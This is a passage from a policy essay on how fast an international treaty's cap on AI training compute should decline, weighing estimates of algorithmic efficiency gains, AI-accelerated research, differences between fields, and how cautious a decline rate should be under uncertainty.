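A ban on research is also hard to verify. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. This seems manageable for the top AI companies, which they estimate have around 5,000 technical staff, perhaps hundreds of them critical. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and they acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers could be difficult to find.

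In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett judges that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Researchers might move to countries that refuse inspections, and states might run secret programmes. But few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if a government recruited many of them.

"A few months" seems too short if the cap can fall. Even at the highest rate Barnett cites, 60-fold a year, a falling cap would take more than a year to get from 10^24 FLOP to MIRI's reporting threshold of 10^22. But Barnett's judgement is reasonable if the cap is fixed and has little margin, because at g = 10 efficiency triples in six months.

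Nobody has measured how much a ban would lower g, but even an imperfect ban could make a large difference. If it prevented 80% of progress, measured on a log scale, a g of 10 would fall to 1.6, and the cap would have to fall about fourfold over three years instead of 1,000-fold. The benefit might be delayed, because companies would already know of methods they hadn't yet used when the ban began.

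### AI systems as researchers

AI models now do part of the research, which could raise g even while a treaty restricts people and chips. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. It concluded that the company's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

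The figure comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimate as 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores range from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

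METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the scores of public models alone could still fit a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend.

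These figures describe overall progress, which combines better methods with growing training compute. If overall progress becomes twice as fast while compute grows no faster than before, methods must be improving more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, makes this argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) and estimates that methods are improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.

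Because efficiency compounds, the new g is the old g raised to the power of 2.5 or 3. If g was 3, it would now be between 16 and 27. If it was 10, it would now be between about 300 and 1,000, which is hard to believe. Either Anthropic's earlier rate was closer to 3, or the index exaggerates the change.

The estimate that covers all developers gives a milder result. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and g was 3, so effective compute grew twelvefold. Speeding that growth up by a factor of 1.4 gives 12^1.4, or about 32-fold a year. Dividing by the fourfold growth in compute leaves a g of 8. If g was 10, the same calculation gives a g of 44.

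The assessment can't show whether this acceleration would continue under a cap, because Anthropic's compute was still growing. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which more capable models do more research work, this work increases total research effort, and the greater effort produces more capable models. How much the extra work increases total effort depends on compute, because researchers have to run experiments to test their ideas.

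Davidson now thinks capable models add much more research labour than he had expected, but he has changed his mind only slightly about the middle step. Progress sped up although compute growth did not, which counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless unless compute grows faster. But experiments could still become a bottleneck once research runs at several times today's pace, and much progress may depend on algorithms that help only at new, larger scales. METR foresaw no significant bottlenecks in the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

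Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so research speed is proportional to the square root of each. To make methods improve two to three times as fast, AI would have to multiply labour by four to nine. That multiple would have to rise as the easy ideas run out, perhaps to ten by now. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

In the same model, a limit that cut experiment compute tenfold would make research about 3.2 times slower, reducing g from 10 to 2.1. If AI multiplied research labour tenfold at the same time, the two effects would cancel out and g would stay at 10. A cap on single runs doesn't reduce experiment compute, so it wouldn't offset the extra labour. The model is crude, and nobody has shown that the balance between labour and compute stays the same after a large cut.

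The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves existing models in use. When they wrote it, they thought it was not obvious that those models could advance superintelligence much through inference alone. METR's assessment makes that assumption doubtful. If today's models can speed up research, somebody could keep improving algorithms without training new models. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would then be far less effective, and that governments would have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it.

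### Three possible schedules

The table below assumes a starting cap of 10^24 FLOP and a pre-treaty g of 10. The low case assumes that the treaty prevents 80% of progress. The high case uses a g of 30. That is close to the value from Cotra's upper figure if the old rate was 3, and below the value from METR's estimate for all developers if the old rate was 10.

| What happens to g | g | Cap after one year | Cap after three years | Years until the cap reaches 10^22 |
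|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much lower | 1.6 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 9.8 |
| Unchanged | 10 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^21 | 2.0 |
| Higher | 30 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 × 10^19 | 1.4 |

In the low case, the treaty could last for a decade before the cap reached MIRI's reporting threshold. Governments could revise the cap once a year without it becoming far too loose or too strict in between. But they would need a research ban that worked, and probably limits on experiments and on research by AI. If a treaty body assumed this case from the start but g was still 10, its cap would be 39 times too high after two years.

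Inspectors would also struggle to tell whether the ban was working. Legal runs above 10^22 FLOP would use only permitted techniques, so they would show little progress even if people were secretly making a lot of it. Inspectors would have to look for better methods in smaller runs, which need no approval, and in any illegal projects they uncovered.

The middle case is the most natural assumption for a cap on individual training runs with no effective research ban. Past innovations rarely took close to 10^24 FLOP to develop, and companies could keep experimenting with their existing chips. The cap would then have to fall about as fast as if it had no effect on research, although progress might slow somewhat once the cap was low enough to prohibit useful experiments.

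In the high case, the cap would have to fall by a quarter every month and would reach 10^22 FLOP in 16 months. After three years, it would be less than a single H100 can do in a day. By then, lowering the cap would no longer be enough. Governments would also have to stop people from using existing models for AI research, which would require inspecting inference as well as training.

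## Do different kinds of AI need different decline rates?

Nearly all the efficiency rates so far come from language models. But a cap on training compute would also apply to models that recognise images, design proteins or drive cars. If methods in those fields improve more slowly, a cap that falls at the language-model rate would force developers there to build worse models every year.

It is hard to say how much slower they improve, because few people have measured it. In 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* noted that only "limited analysis" existed outside image classification, and that is still largely true.

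### Image recognition

The 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). The two OpenAI researchers retrained published designs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed the fewest, and its result gives the doubling time of 16 months and the g of about 1.7.

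The total gain depends on small choices. If AlexNet's training had stopped at 99.6% of its final accuracy, the gain would have been only 30-fold, though the yearly rate would have fallen only from 1.7-fold to 1.6-fold. For a harder target, the accuracy of the later model ResNet-50, efficiency doubled every 17 months.

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu instead fitted a formula to the published results of 124 models. They found that the compute needed halved every nine months, or about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which makes g about 2.5. The 95% interval is 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to a g between 1.4 and 8. They think the earlier figure was lower partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, and partly because old designs benefit from modern software when retrained.

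In 2023 Epoch AI used this vision rate to forecast when AI might transform the economy. Since other kinds of AI might improve faster or slower, its model multiplied the rate by an adjustable factor. The default came from a staff poll and had a median of about two-thirds, so the staff expected slower progress than in vision. Estimates for language models have since mostly exceeded the vision rate, so it is risky to borrow a rate from another field.

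### Games and robots

Hernandez and Brown also compared a few pairs of systems in other fields. The compute needed for a given quality of machine translation fell 61-fold in three years, or about fourfold a year. DeepMind's AlphaZero needed an eighth of the compute to match its predecessor from a year earlier at the board game Go. OpenAI retrained its system for the video game Dota 2 with a fifth of the compute after two months, a rate that would cut the compute more than 15,000-fold if it continued for a year. Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go and Dota figures describe one team's work over a short period, and shouldn't be compared with rates for a whole field.

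They were also unsure how far any of their rates would generalise, because they had chosen tasks that people had spent a lot on and made obvious progress with. Neglected tasks may hardly improve. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a survey of ordinary computer algorithms in which about half of the families had improved little or not at all.

The most systematic study of progress in reinforcement learning is Dorner's *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021). It used published training curves to compare how many samples, or steps of experience, different methods needed to reach the same score. On Atari video games, sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months. On tasks where simulated bodies learn to walk or run, it doubled every 5 to 24 months when the software received exact positions and speeds, and every 4 to 9 months when it received only images.

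These rates can't be used as g, because a developer can reduce the number of samples needed by training on each one several times or by using a bigger network, and both take more operations. This may still be worthwhile for robots, because real machines are slow and break, which makes experience harder to get than compute. Robots could therefore learn from less and less experience while the compute needed to train them stayed the same or rose.

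### Image generators and protein models

There are only isolated comparisons for image generation. *MPDiT* (2026) describes a model that took 8.8% of the training compute of two older ones, DiT and SiT, to produce images of similar quality. DiT dates from late 2022 and SiT from early 2024, so the compute needed fell about twofold a year measured from DiT, or threefold a year measured from SiT. Much of the saving came from training for only a sixth as long. The older models may have trained for longer than they needed to, in which case the comparison exaggerates progress.

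Other results look more dramatic but are even harder to convert into a rate. In *Representation Entanglement for Generation* (2025), a model scored better after 200,000 training steps than an older one did after 7 million, but its training used an image model that others had already trained, and the comparison leaves out that model's compute. *Speedrunning ImageNet Diffusion* (Bhanded, 2025) combined several recent techniques to train a 140-million-parameter model, with results comparable to those of 685-million-parameter models trained for much longer.

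Protein models learn from sequences of amino acids much as language models learn from text. *Computational Protein Science in the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) reports that studies of their efficiency agree that developers don't divide compute optimally between model size and data. In *ProtModernBERT*, Martínez, Flechas Manrique and colleagues (2026) cut training costs by adopting newer design features. Language-model developers had already made both kinds of improvement. A field that has improved slowly can therefore speed up suddenly when someone brings in methods from elsewhere, and if a treaty body had given that field a slow decline rate, its cap would then fall too slowly.

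| Field | Evidence | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | Retrained designs | 1.7 |
| Image recognition, 2012–2022 | Formula fitted to 124 models | 2.5 (95% interval 1.4–8) |
| Atari games | Published training curves | 1.6–2.3, in samples |
| Simulated bodies | Published training curves | 1.4–8, in samples |
| Image generation | One new model against two older ones | Roughly 2–3 |
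| Video generation, protein models, robotics | Nobody seems to have published a compute rate | Unknown |

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) puts the gain in image classification, game-playing and language at tenfold every two to five years, or 1.6× to 3.2× a year. This range fits the older studies but is well below most recent estimates for language models.

### Prices for the same ability

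Rates also differ between the tasks language models perform. Some of the evidence comes from inference prices, because companies publish these but rarely disclose how much compute they used for training.

Epoch AI measured how fast the price of matching an earlier model's score fell on six tests over about three years. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores it tracked, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. One of the steepest falls was for matching GPT-4o on the same science questions, where the price of a million tokens went from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 that December. That 60-fold fall took only seven months, so it becomes much larger when converted to a yearly rate, and Epoch AI is less sure that the fastest falls will last.

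*The Price of Progress* reports lower figures for April 2024 to November 2025. Hans Gundlach and three co-authors calculated the cost of running a whole test, because a reasoning model may have a lower price per token but use far more tokens. They also looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can offer to customers, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of running them. Finally, they removed the effect of cheaper chips. The table gives the yearly fall in price, with 90% intervals.

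| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, without cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD-level science | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) |
| Software engineering | 4.7× (0.7–32) | Too few models | Too few models |

The price of a given score seems to fall twice as fast in mathematics as in science, but the gap disappears for open-weight models. The gap may therefore have more to do with competition than with better methods, although the intervals are too wide to be sure. The rate of decline differs more between levels of ability than between subjects. On the science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

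These figures cover only models that scored better or cost less than earlier ones. With all open-weight models included, the science figure excluding the effect of cheaper chips drops from 3.2× to 0.85×, meaning that costs rose slightly.

### Why prices are poor evidence about training compute

Part of any fall in price comes from companies cutting their profit margins and chips getting cheaper, rather than from better methods. Prices also depend on the type of model. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, but showed no clear trend for the most expensive, because reasoning models cost about 31 times as much as others.

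Even without these effects, a model's price reflects the compute needed to run it, not the training compute that a cap limits. A developer can get the same ability from a smaller model, which takes less compute to run, by training it on much more text. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. If a company did this for a model that had taken 10^24 FLOP to train, the price would fall tenfold, but training the new model would take at least 10^25 FLOP. A treaty body that relied on prices would lower the cap tenfold, although nobody had found a way to reach the same ability with less training compute.

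Distillation also makes small models cheap to run, but their price may not cover the cost of the compute used to train the teacher model, so falling prices can overstate the fall in training compute. Prices can also understate it. If better data lets a developer train a model of the same size on half as much text, the training compute halves but the running cost stays the same.

Tadepalli points out that the threefold fall in inference costs, after excluding the effect of cheaper chips, is close to the 2024 estimate for pretraining. The match is mildly reassuring, but it could easily be a coincidence because the two figures cover different years and different kinds of compute. Prices can show roughly whether progress is fast or slow, but a treaty body can't use them to decide whether to divide its cap by 3 or by 10.

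### One cap for two fields

Suppose general-purpose models improve tenfold a year and another field improves twofold. A single cap starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls tenfold a year. The last two columns give the effective compute of the largest legal run in each field.

| Years | Cap | General-purpose models (g = 10) | Slower field (g = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 10^23 | 10^24 | 2 × 10^23 |
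| 2 | 10^22 | 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 10^21 | 10^24 | 8 × 10^21 |

After two years, the cap has fallen 100-fold but the slower field has become only four times as efficient, so its developers have a twenty-fifth of the effective compute they started with. If the cap instead halved each year to match the slower field's progress, general-purpose developers would have 25 times their starting effective compute after two years.

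The harm to the slower field depends on how near its models are to the cap. If training a useful driving model takes 10^23 FLOP today and the compute needed halves every year, the falling cap would prohibit it after about 17 months. A medical imaging model that takes 10^20 FLOP would stay legal for almost six years, by which time the cap would be far too low to enforce. A single rate would therefore do little damage to small specialised models, so the dispute is about the large ones.

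### Letting general-purpose models set the rate

The simplest policy is to lower one cap for everybody at the rate set by the fastest-improving general-purpose systems. Inspectors would only have to count operations, and developers would gain nothing by relabeling a model. If a harmless field improved even faster, as image generation might, the rate would not change.

If every kind of AI had the same decline rate, people would lose some useful large models for no gain in safety. For example, more compute makes a model that can only read X-rays better at reading X-rays and not at much else.

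A separate cap for each field would avoid this in principle, but the treaty body would need a rate for every field, and the table of measured rates has almost nothing recent. The body would also have to decide which cap applies to a model trained on text, images and protein sequences together.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a lower one of 10^23 FLOP for models trained primarily on biological sequences. Suppose a treaty used the same wording to set caps, with a general cap of 10^24 FLOP and a biological cap of 10^23. A developer could train a model just under the general cap with biological sequences as 40% of the data. That would use about 4 × 10^23 FLOP on biology, four times the biological cap. Applying the strictest relevant cap to the whole run would close that gap, but it would also hold a general model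 to the biological cap if its training data included a few genomes.

### Exemptions for narrow systems

MIRI's draft has one set of limits but invites governments to create exemptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations. With exemptions, someone has to decide which AI systems are narrow enough to be exempt, but no one has to measure how fast each field improves.

Driving is probably the easier case. Inspectors could check in advance that a model will be trained on road footage and sensor readings. But a developer might prefer to start with a general model that can already interpret pictures and language, because that helps a car handle unfamiliar scenes. If the exemption allowed unlimited further training of such a model, it would undo the draft's separate limit on post-training.

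Medical AI is harder to exempt, because a model that designs proteins for new drugs may also be dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological AI, warns that people could misuse the abilities that make these models valuable, and that AI design tools can help change a pathogen's traits. An exemption for anything with a medical purpose would free some of the narrow models that most need control. It would be safer to exempt specific tasks, such as reading scans, and keep models that generate biological sequences under the cap.

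A falling general cap is badly suited to biological models. ESM-3, one of the largest protein models in the 2025 review, has 98 billion parameters and took about 10^24 FLOP to train, which is roughly MIRI's limit. Smaller models could be dangerous and still remain legal for years. A faster decline would not solve this, so they may need a lower limit from the start. Nobody knows what that limit should be, and controls on pathogen data or on companies that make DNA to order might work better than any limit on compute.

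On balance, a single decline rate based on general-purpose models looks best, with governments exempting individual training runs for a few large narrow systems. Each exemption would need its own compute ceiling and a test of the finished model for general abilities. Inspections would also have to become stricter over time. For example, if the ceiling for driving models stays at 10^24 FLOP while the general cap falls tenfold a year from the same level, after two years a developer who secretly trains a general-purpose model under a driving exemption could use 100 times the compute the cap allows.

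## How cautious should the decline rate be when the estimates are so uncertain?

If governments lower the cap too slowly, developers can legally train models above the target level, and one of those might be dangerous. If they lower it too fast, they forbid harmless models, and people lose any benefits those models would have brought. Making one error less likely makes the other more likely, so the best rate depends on how bad each error would be as well as how likely each is.

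### A rule for weighing the two errors

Both errors can be measured by how many factors of ten separate the effective compute the cap allows from the amount governments intended. A logarithmic scale suits this because each tenfold increase seems to add a roughly similar amount of ability. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a rough guess of about one standard deviation of human skill per tenfold increase, with big error bars. Part of the evidence is that OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 were each about one standard deviation better than the last at competitive programming.

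Suppose that each factor of ten by which the cap is too loose does k times as much harm as each factor of ten by which it is too strict. Governments then consider lowering the cap slightly faster than planned. If g turns out lower than the planned rate, the cap was already too strict and the change adds one unit of harm. If g turns out higher, the change removes k units. Let p be the probability that g is lower. The faster decline is worthwhile as long as k(1 − p) is greater than p, so the best rate is the one where they are equal:

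p = k / (k + 1)

If a cap that is too loose is as bad as one that is too tight, k is 1 and governments should use the median estimate of g. If a loose cap is nine times as bad as a tight one, they should use the 90th percentile and accept a one-in-ten chance that the cap falls too slowly. Shopkeepers can use the same rule to decide how much perishable stock to buy. For them, k is the profit lost on a missed sale divided by the loss on an unsold item.

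The table applies the rule to two estimates. Ho's estimate for Epoch AI is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Scher's is 20× a year, with an interval from 2× to 200×. The logarithm of g is assumed to follow a bell curve, which is consistent with both intervals because they are symmetric around their central estimates on a log scale.

| Harm of a loose cap relative to a strict one (k) | Percentile of g | Decline rate from Ho's estimate | Decline rate from Scher's estimate |
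|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 75th | 23 | 67 |
| 9 | 90th | 50 | 200 |
| 19 | 95th | 79 | 380 |
| 99 | 99th | 190 | 1,300 |

The two central estimates differ by a factor of two, but the 90th percentiles differ by a factor of four and the 99th by about seven. The more cautious governments want to be, the more their cap depends on whose uncertainty they adopt. The last two rows are the least trustworthy, because neither Ho nor Scher gave a probability for anything beyond the 80% interval, so those rates come from the bell curve rather than from anyone's judgement about AI.

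### The price of using the 90th percentile

With a starting cap of 10^24 FLOP, Ho's median and 90th percentile give these schedules:

| Decline rate | Years | Cap (FLOP) | Allowed effective compute if g is 2 | Allowed effective compute if g is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 × 10^23 | 5 times too low | 5 times too high |
| 10 | 2 | 1 × 10^22 | 25 times too low | 25 times too high |
| 50 | 1 | 2 × 10^22 | 25 times too low | On target |
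| 50 | 2 | 4 × 10^20 | 625 times too low | On target |

If g is really 10, the cautious schedule still makes the cap 25 times too low after two years. A shortfall of that size is an ordinary result of being cautious, while the 625-fold shortfall occurs when the cautious guess is badly wrong.

With Scher's wider interval, the cap could be much further off in either direction. Dividing it by the median estimate of 20 each year gives 5 × 10^22 FLOP after one year and 2.5 × 10^21 after two. That second-year cap would be 100 times too high if g were 200, or 100 times too low if g were 2. Dividing by the 90th percentile estimate of 200 gives 5 × 10^21 after one year and 2.5 × 10^19 after two, which a single H100 at half its top speed could perform in 14 hours. If g were 2, this second-year cap would be 10,000 times too low.

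### How much worse is a loose cap?

Nobody has measured k, but philosophers have tried to quantify the harm from delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He argues that people die every year of conditions a safe superintelligence might cure, so even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting if waiting doesn't reduce it quickly. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability fast and then pause briefly before using it fully.

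The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He works at Anthropic but wrote it in a personal capacity. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI at about 0.1%. He argues that even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks this is easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

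Suppose, with made-up figures, that a cap ten times too strict delays the benefits of AI by a year, and one ten times too loose adds 3 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If a year's delay is as bad as 1 percentage point of risk, the loose cap does three times as much harm as the strict one, so k is 3 and Ho's estimate gives a decline rate of 23. If a year's delay is only as bad as 0.1 points, k is 30 and the rate is about 100. Governments that agreed on all the technical evidence could therefore still choose very different rates because they disagreed about how much future people matter.

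The calculation probably exaggerates the harm of a strict cap under a treaty like MIRI's. While the treaty bans superintelligence, a lower cap doesn't delay the cures. It mostly deprives people of better ordinary products, and it may slow safety research that needs new models to study.

### Why the error compounds

With a fixed decline rate, the size of the error after several years depends on what kind of uncertainty Ho's interval describes. Suppose first that g is constant but nobody knows its value. If governments choose 10 and the true value is 50, the factor by which the cap is too high grows fivefold every year, so the error in the logarithm of compute grows in proportion to time.

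If each year's g is instead an independent draw from Ho's distribution, a year of unusually fast progress is often followed by a slower one. The errors partly cancel, so the typical error in the logarithm grows only with the square root of time. The table gives the 90th-percentile excess for a cap that falls tenfold a year.

| Years | g constant but unknown | g independent each year |
|---|---|---|
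| 1 | 5× | 5× |
| 2 | 25× | 10× |
| 3 | 125× | 16× |
| 4 | 625× | 25× |

Real technologies show both kinds of uncertainty. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They placed themselves at dates in the past, forecast later costs using only earlier data, and compared the forecasts with what happened. In their basic model, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, in logarithms, is proportional to:

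τ + τ²/m

Here m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the rate. The τ term comes from random shocks that accumulate, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated average rate. With five past yearly changes, shocks cause more of the total error for the first five years, and the error in the average rate causes more after that.

The full formula also multiplies this sum by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of past changes, because a short record gives a poor estimate of the size of the shocks. This factor is 1.3 for ten past changes and 2 for five, and the formula stops working at three. Scher's data cover two and a half years, so the record for modern language models is too short for this method to give a finite error, and uncertainty about the average rate probably matters most.

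Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improved faster were less predictable. The fastest in their data, DNA sequencing, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year, which is slower than nearly all the estimates for matching a language model's capability. Extending their fitted line slightly, to g = 3, implies that progress would be less than 1.3-fold or more than sevenfold in about a third of years. Good and bad years also tended to cluster, so errors grew somewhat faster than they would have if each year's shock were independent.

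If governments have the average rate wrong, they can use new measurements to correct both the cap and the rate. They could not have predicted a one-year shock from any amount of past data, but it requires only a single correction to the cap.

### A faster decline or a lower start?

Governments can be cautious by lowering the cap faster or by starting it lower. Suppose reaching the target level takes 10^26 FLOP on the day of signing. Under a fast decline, the cap starts at 10^26 and falls 50-fold a year. Under a low start, it starts at 10^24 and falls tenfold a year. The table shows the effective compute each schedule allows, as a share of the target.

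| Years | Fast decline, if g is 10 | Low start, if g is 10 | Fast decline, if g is 50 | Low start, if g is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 100% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 1% | 100% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 1% | 100% | 125% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 1% | 100% | 625% |

The low start is much more restrictive at first, because it immediately forbids all training runs between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. The fast decline becomes the stricter of the two after 2.9 years, whatever g is, and its cap keeps falling by a factor of five per year relative to the other. If g is 10, the fast decline forbids more training each year with no gain in safety.

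If g is 50, the low start protects the target for 2.9 years and the fast decline protects it indefinitely. But the fast decline leaves no margin for any other error. If its starting cap were based on figures six months old, the cap would be seven times too high from the first day and would stay that way. With figures equally old, the low start would still hold for about 20 months. If g is 200, the top of Scher's interval, the fast decline fails at once, while the low start holds for a year and a half.

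A low start gives better protection in the early years, when governments know least about g, and a fast decline protects for longer if nobody revises the rate. I would choose the low start, provided that the treaty body actually measures progress and adjusts the rate within those first two or three years, which is a demanding condition. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, cites a survey in which American agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a definite interval for doing so. If the treaty's members are likely to deadlock, a faster decline written into the treaty is safer.

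Both schedules reach the limits of enforcement at about the same time. The low start falls to MIRI's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP after two years, and the fast decline does so after about two years and four months.

### The case for strong caution

MIRI argues for caution because we know so little, and compares the situation to driving in fog near a cliff. In terms of the rule above, MIRI thinks k is very large.

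Barnett adds that some mistakes may be almost impossible to undo. If a developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model and then deletes it, other governments have no reliable way to check that every copy is gone. Training a frontier model normally creates many copies on different chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. The parameters of the best open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Although a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, a few can run it, so containing it would mean monitoring small clusters everywhere.

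The simple quantile rule is too lenient because it treats the harm from a loose cap as proportional to the size of the error and assumes that correcting the error stops the harm. But one training run during a brief period when the cap is too high could produce a model that outlasts any correction. If a cap turns out to be too strict, governments can relax it, and the main loss is the time that has passed.

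The fog comparison still doesn't establish how fast the cap should fall. If the cap starts a thousandfold below the danger line and falls tenfold a year, capped training runs would take more than four years to reach the line even if g is 50. Governments that measured progress every few months would probably notice before then. Irreversible harm is therefore a better argument for a wide margin and frequent measurement than for the fastest possible decline. MIRI could fairly answer that nobody knows whether the margin is a thousandfold or threefold. I find that a persuasive reason to reject the median rate, but it doesn't help governments choose between rates of 50 and 200.

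Carlsmith supports restraint but warns against very high absolute standards for lifting it, such as a formal proof that further development is safe. Other dangers continue during the wait, so governments should weigh the harms and benefits of each extra year. The same reasoning applies to the decline rate. Once governments have dealt with most of the risk, moving from the 95th percentile to the 99th makes the cap much stricter and removes little of the remaining risk.

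### The case against

The lower the cap, the more models it forbids. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, two models had used more than 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and over 200 had by the time of the article. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, 81 of them above 10^26. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a threshold of 10^24 FLOP as the most cautious option, but says it may create unnecessary burdens. That judgement is about thresholds that trigger extra scrutiny, and a ban at the same level would be far more burdensome.

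These counts overstate the loss somewhat, because MIRI's draft leaves existing models in use. The loss also depends on g, since a cap that falls exactly as fast as efficiency improves leaves developers able to do everything they could at the start.

A cap that is too strict could also be dangerous. Carlsmith worries that badly calibrated restraint could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. If a government left the treaty because the cap was holding back harmless industries, its developers would no longer face any limit. This possibility lowers k, since a cap that is too strict could also cause some of the harm of one that is too loose.

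Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, makes a broader objection in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and says that no government has justified the threshold it chose. Hooker's evidence includes small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Hooker argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so they can't tell whether a threshold is in the right place.

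Part of this evidence is about parameter counts rather than compute. Qwen3-8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters but took about five times as much compute to train, because it was trained on far more text. Hooker's examples also compare older models with newer ones. We would expect a small new model to beat a large old one if efficiency is improving, and that improvement is the reason for lowering the cap.

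Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* answers this kind of criticism by arguing that the best language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. That argument is weaker now that Anthropic has disclosed that some of its models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too imperfect a proxy for risk to decide when a risky activity may go ahead, which is how a cap uses it. MIRI answers that governments have nothing better to measure before a model exists. Still, a weak link between compute and risk limits how precise the decline rate needs to be. Some models have used their compute 41 times as efficiently as others from the same company and period. Choosing a rate of 50 instead of 10 changes the cap fivefold after one year, which is small by comparison, but 125-fold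 after three years, when the choice matters even if compute is a crude measure.

Another objection is that the intervals are wide because the methods are poor. Scher's analysis gave 30,000× a year for one level of capability, and a government that sets its cap by the upper end of an interval gives the most weight to results like that. Better research might show that g was never near 200. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher replied to Shah's version of this objection that the spread is only a reason not to be confident in any particular number. Even the low results were mostly above the 3× that Scher had previously believed.

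Scher is right that bad data don't make fast progress less likely. But underestimated compute and training towards tests both push estimates of g up, so governments should correct for these errors before choosing a percentile. Otherwise they would add a safety margin to a number that is already too high.

### What would narrow the interval

Better measurements would let governments lower the cap more slowly without taking more risk. Suppose research left Ho's central estimate at 10 but halved the width of the interval on a log scale, so that it ran from 4.5 to 22. Governments that wanted to use the 90th percentile could then lower the cap 22-fold a year instead of 50-fold. After two years, developers would have five times as much compute as under the 50-fold rate, with the same one-in-ten chance that the cap had fallen too slowly.

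The quickest way to improve the estimates would be for AI companies to disclose how much compute they used to train each model, split between pretraining and post-training, which researchers now have to guess. Companies would be reluctant to do this. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI hesitated to publish even its perplexity record, because competitors could see from it where the company stands. Under a treaty, companies could give the figures to inspectors in confidence.

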